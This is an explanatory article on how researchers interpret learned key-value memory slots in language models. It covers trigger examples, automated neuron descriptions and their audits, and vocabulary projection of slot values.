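# Interpreting learned memory slots in language models

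## What a learned memory slot is

A large language model stores what it learned from text in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A model that completes "The capital of Norway is" with "Oslo" must store that connection somewhere in its parameters, but they aren't labeled, so nobody can simply look it up. One way to search for it is to examine the parts of the model that are structured like a memory. Each of these parts is a long list of entries. An entry tests the current text and, if the text passes, adds something to the model's computation. Researchers call such an entry a slot, a memory cell or, in ordinary models, a neuron.

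Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain the inner workings of neural networks, study what a slot holds by collecting the texts that activate it, translating its contribution into words, or switching it off and observing what changes. Some slots belong to layers that engineers built as memories, but most exist because the feed-forward layer, a standard component of language models, happens to have the mathematical form of one.

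### Tokens, the residual stream and the output matrix

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. It first looks up a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, for each input token. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, this vector is the first state of the residual stream, which is the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

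*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes a transformer block as two additions to the stream. Attention, which carries information between token positions, adds its result first, and then the feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, adds its own. The stream's final state is therefore the starting vector plus every later contribution, and a researcher can pull one term out of that sum and study it. The survey's equations leave out normalisation, which rescales the stream before it enters a layer. In a real model, the terms separate less cleanly because the size of one contribution affects how much the others count.

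At the end, the model multiplies the stream by the output matrix, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so the probabilities are positive and sum to one. The output matrix can multiply any vector of the right length, including one from the middle of the model.

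### Keys, values and coefficients

A memory slot is a pair of learned vectors, a key and a value. The layer compares the key with its current input to get a number, the coefficient. It then multiplies the value by the coefficient and adds the result to the residual stream. The comparison is usually a dot product, which multiplies the key and the input entry by entry and adds up the products. The dot product is large when the key and the input point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions.

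Having separate key and value vectors lets training shape keys to tell situations apart and values to be useful once retrieved. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, compare this arrangement to a book with an index, which helps a reader find a page but doesn't contain the page's content. Interpreting a slot therefore requires investigating both what activates it and what it then contributes, since the two need not resemble each other.

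The case for treating ordinary feed-forward layers this way rests on two formulas that Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, set side by side. The feed-forward layer computes

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

and a memory network, an earlier design that its inventors intended as a memory, computes

MN(x) = softmax(xKᵀ)V

Here x is the input vector, K is a matrix with one key per row, and V is a matrix with one value per row. The product xKᵀ is the list of dot products between the input and every key. The function f turns each dot product into a coefficient. In the classic version f is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying by V then adds up the values, each weighted by its coefficient. (Both formulas omit the constant terms, called biases, that many models include.)

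Three slots and an input of two numbers are enough to see it work. Let x = (1, 2).

| Slot | Key | Dot product with x | Coefficient (ReLU) | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | (−3, 1) | (0, 0) |

The layer's output is (2, 2). The third slot stays silent, and its value makes no difference to this input.

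With softmax in place of ReLU, the coefficients become roughly 0.26, 0.71 and 0.04, and the output is about (0.41, 0.74). The third slot now contributes a little, since softmax never gives exactly zero. Doubling the input to (2, 4) doubles the first slot's dot product but lowers its softmax coefficient to 0.12, because the second slot's dot product grows by more. Under ReLU, every coefficient doubles. So a slot's coefficient depends only on its own dot product in a feed-forward layer, but on every slot's dot product in a memory network.

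The size of a ReLU coefficient means little by itself, though. Replacing the first slot's key with (2, 0) and its value with (1, 0) doubles the coefficient but leaves the contribution unchanged. It is safe to compare one slot's coefficient across many texts, but comparing coefficients between slots requires accounting for the lengths of their values.

Real layers do this on a larger scale. The model that Geva and colleagues studied has 16 layers with 4,096 slots each, 65,536 in all, and each key and value has 1,024 numbers. A typical input gave between 10% and 50% of a layer's slots a coefficient above zero. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer of this kind, which is a good reason to try to interpret them. The likeness to a memory was already known. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) traces it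 to an appendix in one version of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Geva and colleagues added the question of what such a memory might contain.

### Gated layers, where a slot can subtract

Most recent models no longer use plain ReLU layers. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed several gated replacements, and one of them, SwiGLU, became widely used. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that use it.

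A SwiGLU slot has three vectors where a ReLU slot has two. Two of them read the input, a gate vector g and a linear input vector u, and the third is the value. The coefficient is

c = Swish(x·g) × (x·u)

Swish multiplies a number by a smooth function of that number that rises from 0 to 1. The result is close to the number itself for large positive numbers, slightly below zero for moderately negative ones, and close to zero for very negative ones. The second factor has no lower limit.

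Suppose the first slot of the example has a gate vector (1, 0) and an input vector (0, 1), and keeps its value (2, 0). For x = (1, 2), the coefficient is 0.73 × 2, about 1.46, so the slot adds (2.92, 0) to the stream. For x = (1, −2), the gate is still 0.73 but the coefficient is about −1.46, so the slot subtracts (2.92, 0).

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) gives a more linguistic example. Suppose the gate vector detects that a verb should come next, while the input vector and the value both point in the direction for the word "review". When a verb should come next, the slot pushes the model's hidden state further in whichever direction it already points, towards "review" or away from it.

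Gerstner and Schütze also point out that reversing the signs of both the input vector and the value leaves the slot's behavior unchanged. The sign of a value in a gated layer is therefore arbitrary until someone checks it against the vectors that read the input. A researcher who translates such a value into words and gets "review" does not yet know whether the slot promotes the word, suppresses it, or does both in different texts. Counting active slots is also harder in a gated layer. With ReLU, a slot is silent when its coefficient is zero, but a SwiGLU coefficient is almost never exactly zero, so researchers have to pick a threshold.

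### Where slots occur

The largest models split the feed-forward layer into a mixture of experts, a set of smaller feed-forward layers of which only a few run for each token. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this the standard for frontier models. Each expert has its own slots, which can respond only if the model first selects that expert.

Other architectures make the memory explicit. In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) drew on the resemblance between the two formulas and replaced the feed-forward layers with extra key-value pairs in attention. These pairs are the same for every text, and attention uses them alongside the pairs it computes from the context. Language modelling performance held up, which is decent evidence that feed-forward layers were doing something a memory can do,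 but it doesn't show what any particular pair contains.

Memory layers are designed to have many slots. Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, replaced a feed-forward layer with a memory of 262,144 slots. Each slot's key is made of two halves, which makes the search for the best matches fast. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, scaled the same idea from about one million slots to 64 million.

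A phrase table finds its rows without a search. In the general form that *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) describes, a hash function, which is a fixed rule, computes the row numbers from the input tokens alone. Engram, the phrase table that Cheng and colleagues built, compares key and input only after the lookup. It derives a key and a value from the fetched rows, and a single gate between 0 and 1 scales the contribution of all the rows. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) finds Engram layers in two blocks of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a production-scale model.

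All of these slots get their content in training and keep it. In *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, Zhao and Jones (2026) built a memory layer whose slots keep changing while the model runs. After each chunk of text, the layer takes a small training step that rewrites the slots it just read so that they reproduce vectors from that text. Zhao and Jones call this episodic memory, which holds information from the current text, and distinguish it from the semantic memory formed in ordinary training.

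| Family | How the model addresses a slot | Slots read per token | When the slot gets its content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons | It compares the input with every key | All; 10–50% had a coefficient above zero in the ReLU model of Geva and colleagues | Training |
| Persistent memory vectors | It compares the input with every key, in competition with the tokens of the context | All, in unequal shares | Training |
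| Memory layers | A learned search finds the best-matching keys | Few: 128 of 262,144 in the main set-up of Lample and colleagues | Training |
| Phrase tables | A hash of the last few tokens gives the row | A fixed number, whatever the text | Training |
| Slots written during use | A learned search, as in memory layers | Few: 8 of 262,144 for Zhao and Jones | Training, and again while the model runs |

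The addressing column matters most to someone trying to interpret slots. Anyone with the hash function can work out which phrases lead to a given row of a phrase table, without running the model. In the other families, the trigger is a direction in the space of activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text), and researchers have to discover by experiment what sort of text produces activations in that direction.

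### The attention cache and retrieved text

Attention also uses keys and values, so its pairs are easy to confuse with learned memory slots. As Zhao and Jones describe it, ordinary attention stores one key-value pair for every past token and compares the current query with all of them. Software that runs language models caches these pairs to avoid recomputing them. But the pairs are activations computed from the current text, so they don't carry over to a new conversation. In a memory layer, the keys and values are trainable parameters, a distinction Berges and colleagues also make. The two kinds of pairs differ only in where they come from. In the layer that Sukhbaatar and colleagues built, learned pairs and context pairs share one softmax and are used in the same formula.

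Every entry in the cache belongs to a known position in a known text, although attention may already have mixed in information from earlier positions. A learned slot doesn't come from any such position, so there are different things to find out about it. Slots written during use fall somewhere between the two. They count as slots here because they form a fixed set of addressable parameters that the model rewrites, whereas the cache gains an entry with every token.

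A database of retrieved text is even less like a learned memory slot. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program fetches documents from outside the model and puts them into its input. Anyone can read those documents to see what each entry holds, though it may still be hard to tell what the model does with them.

### Any linear layer is a memory of its training errors

How much does it tell us that a component has the form of a memory? There is a result that should lower expectations.

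A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, with no function f in between. Gradient descent, the basic training procedure, feeds the layer an input xₜ and computes an error signal eₜ, the small change in the layer's output that would have reduced the model's error. It then adds to W the outer product of the two, a matrix that contains every entry of xₜ multiplied by every entry of eₜ. After many steps the matrix is

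W = W₀ + Σₜ xₜᵀeₜ

where W₀ is the random starting matrix. Multiply a new input x by this sum, and the layer's output becomes

xW = xW₀ + Σₜ (x·xₜ)eₜ

The second term is a key-value memory. Each training input is a key, each error signal is a value, and the dot product between the new input and a training input is the coefficient on that value. Irie and colleagues credit the underlying mathematics to work from the 1960s. Gershman and colleagues, reviewing the result, describe the layer as memorising the errors it made in training. The form is exact for plain gradient descent, but optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's update separately, which breaks the outer-product structure.

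Linear layers are everywhere in a neural network, so by this standard nearly all of a transformer is a memory, and the label doesn't distinguish one part from another. It applies even to the matrix of keys inside each feed-forward layer. Each key is then its random starting vector plus a sum of all the inputs the layer received in training, weighted by errors.

This memory does at least have slots with known contents, so one can check how far single slots explain what a network does. Irie and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and recorded every input to each layer, which gave 384,000 slots per layer. They then gave it a test image of a 6, which it classified correctly. Some of the slots with the highest coefficients came from images of zeros. Only when the researchers added up the coefficients for each digit did the sixes come out ahead. Across the test set,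 for images that the network got right, the digit with the largest total in the last layer matched the network's answer about 85% of the time. For images that it got wrong, the figure was 60%. Most of the explanation lay in the crowd of slots, and even the crowd left a good deal out. (They looked only at coefficients. Weighting these by the size of the error signals showed no consistent trend.)

A network can also store training examples without being able to use them well. After a network trained on digits was trained further on pictures of clothing, its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. In the rewritten form, every digit example is still in the sum with its error signal intact, but the clothing slots also respond to digits, and their contributions outweigh those of the digit slots.

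A deeper problem is that the list of slots is not unique, as Irie and colleagues remark. If we remove the ReLU from the three-slot example, the coefficients for x = (1, 2) are 1, 2 and −1, and the output is (5, 1). But two slots, with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values (5, −1) and (0, 1), give the same output as the three for this and every other input. No experiment on the layer's behaviour could therefore show whether it holds three memories or two.

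Putting ReLU back removes most of this freedom. ReLU acts on each dot product separately, so merging or mixing slots generally changes the output, although reordering them or rescaling them as shown earlier does not. This restriction is the best argument for treating neurons as real units of the computation, but it doesn't make them interpretable. A neuron can be a definite unit and still respond to unrelated texts, and the formula FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V also holds for an untrained layer with random weights.

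Researchers have to measure whether trained slots have content that people can recognise. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) did so with current benchmarks in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They found that feed-forward slots were about as interpretable as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activations into readable parts.

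## What makes a slot respond

Researchers work out what kind of text a slot responds to by looking for its trigger pattern, a property shared by the texts with the highest coefficients, because the numbers in the slot's key don't reveal it. They run the model over a large corpus, record the slot's coefficient at every token position, and sort the positions by coefficient. They then read the text leading up to each of the top few dozen positions. These texts are the slot's trigger examples. A gated layer needs two lists per slot, one for the most positive coefficients and one for the most negative, because a strongly negative coefficient changes the output as much as a strongly positive one.

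The model compares a slot's key with the vector at a single position, and the text is a stand-in for that vector. Attention has already added information from earlier positions to the vector, so a slot can respond to the topic of a whole sentence.

### The patterns in a Wikipedia model

Geva and colleagues assumed that a slot's content comes from the training data, so they searched WikiText-103, the roughly 100 million words of Wikipedia on which their 16-layer model was trained. They computed coefficients for every prefix of every sentence. For example, the prefixes of "I love dogs" are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".

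Graduate students in language processing examined ten randomly chosen slots from each layer, 160 of the 65,536 in total. For each slot, one student read the 25 prefixes that activated it most strongly and looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. The student labelled each pattern shallow (a repeated word or phrase) or semantic (a shared topic or meaning).

Every slot had at least one pattern, and the average was 3.6. Depending on the layer, 65% to 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. Shallow patterns were dominant in layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns were dominant in layers 10 to 16. The top prefixes for one slot in layer 1 ended in "substitutes", whatever the sentence was about. Those for a slot in layer 6 ended in "base" or "bases" and were also about the military. A slot in layer 13 responded to unfinished time ranges, such as "between 3 pm and 7". The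 prefixes for a slot in layer 16 were about television shows but had no obvious wording in common.

For 1,600 slots, the researchers also took the top 50 prefixes, deleted the first token, the last token or a random one, and measured the coefficient again. Deleting the last token generally changed the coefficient more than deleting the first. The last token mattered less in the upper layers, as expected if those slots respond to topics, because a sentence about television is usually still about television without its final word. This is stronger evidence than the students' labels because it tests what happens to the coefficient when the text changes, whereas the students read texts that the ranking had already selected.

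### From a shared pattern to a detector

To count as a television detector, a slot must generally respond to texts about television, and the texts it responds to must generally be about television. A list of its top 25 prefixes establishes neither condition, even if all 25 are about television. A slot could produce the same list while ignoring most television texts and responding only a little less strongly to many other subjects.

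The students read only 25 prefixes for each slot, a very small fraction of those that activated the average slot. A typical input activated at least a tenth of a layer's slots, so the average slot must have responded to at least a tenth of the inputs. In a corpus of this size, that is around ten million prefixes or more.

The standard for a pattern was also low. It had to appear in only three of 25 prefixes (12%), and the students could propose any patterns they liked, including several per slot. Geva and colleagues argued that random sentences would be unlikely to pass, which is plausible, but they didn't check by having the students label random sentences. They also didn't rank the corpus by a random vector in place of a learned key. If random vectors produce lists that look just as meaningful, then finding a pattern is weak evidence about what the model learned.

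### One neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran both comparisons on BERT, an older language model from Google. They represented each sentence by the vector that BERT's last layer produces at a special token. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of this vector, not feed-forward slots, but the procedure is the same, with a coordinate or a random direction in place of the key.

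They started with questions from the website Quora. The top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel", so the neuron seemed to detect song titles. With sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples began with a date and described historical events. With sentences from novels, they described people handling small objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

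The researchers then showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how each set had come about. Two annotators judged every set.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

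Geva and colleagues were right that random sentences seldom show a clear pattern. But random directions showed clear patterns as often as neurons did, and the patterns were equally strong, covering about seven of the ten sentences in both cases.

A short piece of mathematics explains why this can happen. For any two input vectors x and y and any key k,

|x·k − y·k| ≤ |x − y| × |k|

where the bars around a vector mean its length. If two texts have vectors close together, every key of a given length must give them similar dot products, whether training or a random number generator produced the key. BERT places similar sentences close together. When one question about a song reaches the top of a list, others like it tend to come along.

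The change of meaning between corpora has a related cause. A simple classifier could tell from a sentence's vector which corpus it came from, so each corpus occupies its own region, and the sentences furthest along a given direction belong to a different cluster in each. Unusual sentences also turn up again and again. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top examples for 56 neurons, and the most distant 1% of the Quora sentences supplied 48% of all top places. (The illusion remained when the researchers left these sentences out.)

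Some neurons did keep a meaning across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any single corpus, and for 1.9% in all four.

Random directions did just as well as BERT's coordinates, which is unsurprising because no function like ReLU acts on those coordinates one by one. Such a function does act on each feed-forward slot, so these slots might do better than random keys. But the inequality still applies to them, and it makes a pattern among top examples easy to find.

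The choice of corpus matters less for the model that Geva and colleagues studied, which was trained only on WikiText-103. For a model trained on much of the web, any corpus a researcher can search is a small sample. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests two ways to reduce the risk of being misled by such a sample. It concentrates on neurons tied to one next token, which should behave more consistently. It also draws its texts from The Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each set of top examples came from at least two of them, which is a sensible check, though two is not many.

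### Descriptions written by a model

Nobody can read trigger examples for hundreds of thousands of slots. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the job to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and had it describe all 307,200 neurons of the older GPT-2 XL. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. GPT-4 receives five trigger examples of 64 tokens each, with the neuron's activation (its coefficient) marked for each token, and writes a short description.
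2. GPT-4 receives only the description and some new texts. It predicts the activation on every token as a whole number from 0 to 10.
3. A program computes the correlation between predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and a score near 0 means that the description is no help.

The second step, called simulation, tests whether a description is good by using it to make a prediction that can be wrong.

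According to OpenAI's summary of the project, the vast majority of GPT-4's neuron descriptions scored poorly, though more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did. OpenAI noted that some neurons may do things no short description can cover, and that even a high-scoring description captures a correlation, which could break down on unfamiliar text.

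In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested a sample of 300 high-scoring neurons, those with scores of at least 0.8. They measured precision and recall, which a list of top examples doesn't show. They defined precision as the share of texts fitting the description that activate the neuron, and recall as the share of texts activating the neuron that fit the description. To measure precision, they had another model write 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put them into sentences. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for texts that activated the neuron.

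Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. On average, about a third of the texts that fit a neuron's description didn't activate it, and half of the texts that did activate it didn't fit the description. A neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was active for a Wednesday but not for a Thursday, and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. These were the best-scoring descriptions out of 307,200 neurons. Within the sample, descriptions that GPT-4 scored higher did not do better in the audit (the correlation was −0.1).

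Descriptions this loose could get high scores because of how Bills and colleagues chose the test texts. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001", which is wrong half the time. The scoring used five texts with top activations, which all contain "2000", and five random texts. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5%. Otherwise, the simulation makes no mistake, and the wrong description can get a perfect score.

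*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points to the same weakness. It tests 17 scoring formulas on GPT-2 models, using neurons whose correct descriptions are known, to see how reliably each formula favours those descriptions. Plain correlation came first, scoring at least 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation computed only on top and random texts came fifteenth, scoring 0.67 for the small model and 0.77 for the XL one. Correlation therefore works well if the texts include the awkward cases.

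The audit may have underrated the descriptions, because it counted any activation above zero as a response, however faint. If a neuron responds strongly to weekdays and very weakly to a thousand other things, the description "weekdays" would have poor recall. Whether that is fair depends on whether the weak responses have any effect.

### Better descriptions, and a judge that inflates the score

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues extended the method to a more recent model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and described all 458,752 of its neurons. They searched a million chatbot conversations and ten billion tokens of web text. Because the model has gated layers, they kept separate lists of the text that produced the most positive and the most negative coefficients. For one neuron, the negative list was about the Pacific Northwest, including Portland and Puget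 Sound, while the positive list contained phrases such as "east coast" and "Eastern Sierra".

Their main improvement was to write many descriptions and keep the best. A model proposed 25 candidates for each list, and a second model they had trained to simulate neurons scored them. The gain can be large. Among five candidates for one neuron, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The project cost under five cents per neuron.

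On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert, one of the researchers, could see the simulator's scores and revise, but wrote only about three descriptions per neuron. When the researchers rescored the same descriptions with a larger model that they had not trained for the task, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, so the scores depend on the simulator as well as the descriptions. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator may pick up links between wordings and activations that no human reader would understand.

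Their test texts were again mostly top examples, 20 for each list plus five random texts. They came across "bible" neurons that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible, as one would expect from a test that seldom includes such texts.

Simulation is also slow, as it needs a prediction for every token. In detection, a faster test, a judge model reads whole passages and predicts only which ones activate the slot. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) lists detection among the standard alternatives, together with contrastive tests, which add distractor texts. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced five scoring methods that need less compute than simulation. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, put the cost of describing 1.5 million sparse-autoencoder features of GPT-2 at $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

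### Goodfire's tests of 2026

The most favourable results so far come from the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with gated layers. Their AI agents ran experiments on a neuron before describing it, whereas earlier systems worked from a fixed list of examples. The researchers then tested the descriptions in several ways.

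In the detection test, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would respond strongly in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This figure is not comparable to the lower ones for GPT-2 XL, because random text is easy to rule out. Someone who knows only that a neuron has something to do with football can tell its trigger examples from random passages, even if the neuron responds only to penalty kicks. Huang and colleagues tested the equivalent of other football texts, and the older descriptions did poorly on them.

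Their simulation test improves on correlation because it measures the effect on the model's predictions. Switching a neuron off makes those predictions worse. The researchers replaced the real coefficients with simulated ones, derived from the description alone, wherever the neuron would have responded strongly. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could at best repair. Errors count more in this test on tokens where the neuron matters more. A description that only names the right general topic can't do well, because the judge has to predict the strength of the response token by token.

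In the test called input synthesis, a model used the description to write new text. Some of this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. This partly answers the objection from BERT, since a description that reflected only the quirks of one corpus should be a poor guide to writing texts outside it. It is evidence about one direction only, however. It shows that texts made to fit the description activate the neuron, and leaves open what else does. (A further test, mode classification, concerns the distinct roles, or modes, into which the researchers divide a neuron's responses.)

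Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's error by only 2.9%, and that most of a neuron's influence came from coefficients in the top or bottom 3% of its range. If that holds for other models, the audit of GPT-2 XL was too strict in counting every faint activation. Reading only the top examples is still not enough, because the top 3% of ten billion tokens is 300 million positions, and a list of 20 or 25 includes only the most extreme of them.

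In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic selected neurons by their trigger examples, their descriptions and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search and similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Trigger patterns therefore carry over to new text well enough to be useful.

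Finding what makes a slot respond still depends on a corpus. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a forum reply to Goodfire, notes that the field set out to explain and predict what models do in unexpected situations, including ones unlike their training data. Ordinary text contains few such situations, however much of it one searches. Input synthesis can go beyond the corpus, but only to the kinds of input that the existing description suggests.

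Even an accurate list of triggers can miss what they have in common. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds "John" to the prediction, but the neuron's description from Choi and colleagues' method doesn't mention John.

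## What a slot adds to the prediction

Choi and colleagues' method misses the name "John" because it describes only what activates a neuron, and the name is in what the neuron adds. The neuron adds its value multiplied by a coefficient. Only the coefficient changes from one token to the next, so a researcher can examine the value without running any text through the model.

The usual way to translate a value into words is vocabulary projection, which multiplies the value by the model's output matrix to see which tokens' scores it raises most.

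### Scoring every token against a value

Geva and colleagues write the projection as

p = softmax(vE)

where v is the value and E is the output matrix, with one column for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the value with a token's column is that token's score.

To try this on the three-slot example, we use a vocabulary of three tokens, with the columns A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.8, 0.8).

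| Slot | Value | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | A |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | B |
| 3 | (−3, 1) | −3 | 1 | −1.6 | B |

Without the coefficient, softmax turns the first slot's scores into probabilities of about 0.55 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.37 for C. A coefficient of 2 doubles the scores to 4, 0 and 3.2, and the probabilities become 0.68, 0.01 and 0.31. The ranking is still A, C, B, because multiplying every score by the same positive number preserves their order. The ranking therefore depends only on the slot's value, but the probabilities also depend on the coefficient, which varies with the text.

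Gated layers allow negative coefficients, which reverse the ranking. With a coefficient of −1, the scores are −2, 0 and −1.6, so B comes first and A comes last. Both ends of the list therefore matter for a gated slot.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out what such a contribution does to a prediction that is already under way. If the stream is x and the slot adds its value v with coefficient m, the new probability of a token with column e is proportional to

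exp(e·x) × exp(m × e·v)

The slot multiplies each token's old weight by its own factor. Because probabilities must sum to one, a token's probability rises only if its factor is larger than the average factor, weighted by the current probabilities. Their conclusion that a positive score raises a token's probability and a negative score lowers it is therefore nearly right, but only the top token on a slot's list is certain not to lose probability. Suppose the stream is already (2, 0) and the first slot adds another (2, 0). The score of C rises by 1.6, but its probability falls from 0.37 to 0.31 because A's score rises more.

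### Whether a value names the next word

Geva and colleagues suspected that a slot's key recognises a pattern and its value predicts what usually follows that pattern. They tested this on all 65,536 slots of their Wikipedia model. For each slot, they compared the value's top token with the token that came next in the slot's strongest trigger example.

The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 on, agreement rose quickly and reached 3.5%. A token drawn at random from the vocabulary of about 270,000 would match 0.0004% of the time.

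Random drawing is a weak baseline, though. "The" makes up about one word in twenty of English prose, so a layer whose values all favoured "the" might also reach a few per cent. The values the researchers printed don't seem to favour "the", since their top tokens include "jail" and "extratropical". Still, pairing each value with the trigger example of a different slot would have been a fairer comparison.

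The test is also too strict in one respect. A slot that responds to television shows could reasonably favour "episode" when the text continues with "season", but the test would count that as a failure. A less strict measure, the position of the true next token in the value's ranking, also improved towards the upper layers.

The researchers then took the 100 values whose top token had the highest probability, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the top token was the real next token in at least one of the slot's 50 strongest trigger examples. The other 54 had no match. One value's top token was "part", and "part" came next in 92% of its trigger examples, such as a sentence about a ship that served only briefly "owing in large part". The rate was 84% for "line", 68% for "each" and only 4% for "jail".

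Choosing slots by highest probability is also slightly odd, because a longer value gives more extreme probabilities. The rescaling shown earlier shortens the first slot's value to (1, 0) without changing the slot's contribution, but it lowers the probability of A in the projection from 0.55 to 0.46. Some slots may have been chosen because their values are long and their coefficients small.

In the upper layers of this model, some slots pair a pattern with its likely continuation, as a memory for phrases would. This test didn't detect such a pairing in most slots.

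### Values that favour a topic

In the 2022 study, Geva and colleagues asked the looser question of whether the top tokens in a value's list have anything in common. They gave graduate students the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each of 160 values from the Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2. A pattern counted only if it covered at least four of the 30 tokens. The students also labelled lists for random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real values.

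| | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top tokens that fitted a pattern, real values | 55.1% | 37% |
| Top tokens that fitted a pattern, random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Average patterns per real value | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Average patterns per random vector | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |

One value in GPT-2 favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". Another favoured "which", "whose" and "whom". A value in the Wikipedia model favoured adverbs such as "largely" and "rapidly".

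The learned vectors passed this comparison with random vectors, which BERT's coordinates failed when Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at top sentences. The difference is even larger for meaning alone. In GPT-2, 24.9% of the real values' top tokens belonged to a semantic pattern, against 4% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, whose vocabulary is full of names, the random vectors produced no semantic or grammatical patterns. With only ten random vectors for each model, the exact rates are uncertain, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

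The researchers think they undercounted. A student needed an average of 8.5 minutes per value, and the lists contained rare words and word fragments without context. A pattern such as villages near European rivers is easy to miss.

Experiments can test a reading of this kind. If a value promotes polite words, increasing its coefficient should make the model more polite. The researchers picked ten values in GPT-2 whose lists contained words like "safe" and "thank", which took them under five minutes. They fixed the coefficients of these values at 3, a fairly high number, and had the model continue 1,225 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Banning a list of offensive words only lowered it to 46.9%. When an automatic toxicity scorer chose the ten values instead, the share was 52.7%, so switching on any ten harmless-looking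 values was not enough to match the effect of the hand-picked ones.

The treatment also raised GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 21.7 to 25.3. The experiment forced these values on for every token, which is not how the model uses them, but it does confirm that the lists describe a real effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap found a similar effect in more recent open models, where the output vectors of neurons steer behaviour about as well as methods that require training.

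### Why projection misses what early slots do

Readable patterns turned up in every layer, including layers 1 to 10, where values almost never matched the next token. Depending on the layer, 40% to 70% of top tokens fitted a pattern in the Wikipedia model, and 20% to 65% did in GPT-2. An early slot may add the information that a text is about food, and later layers may use that to choose a word.

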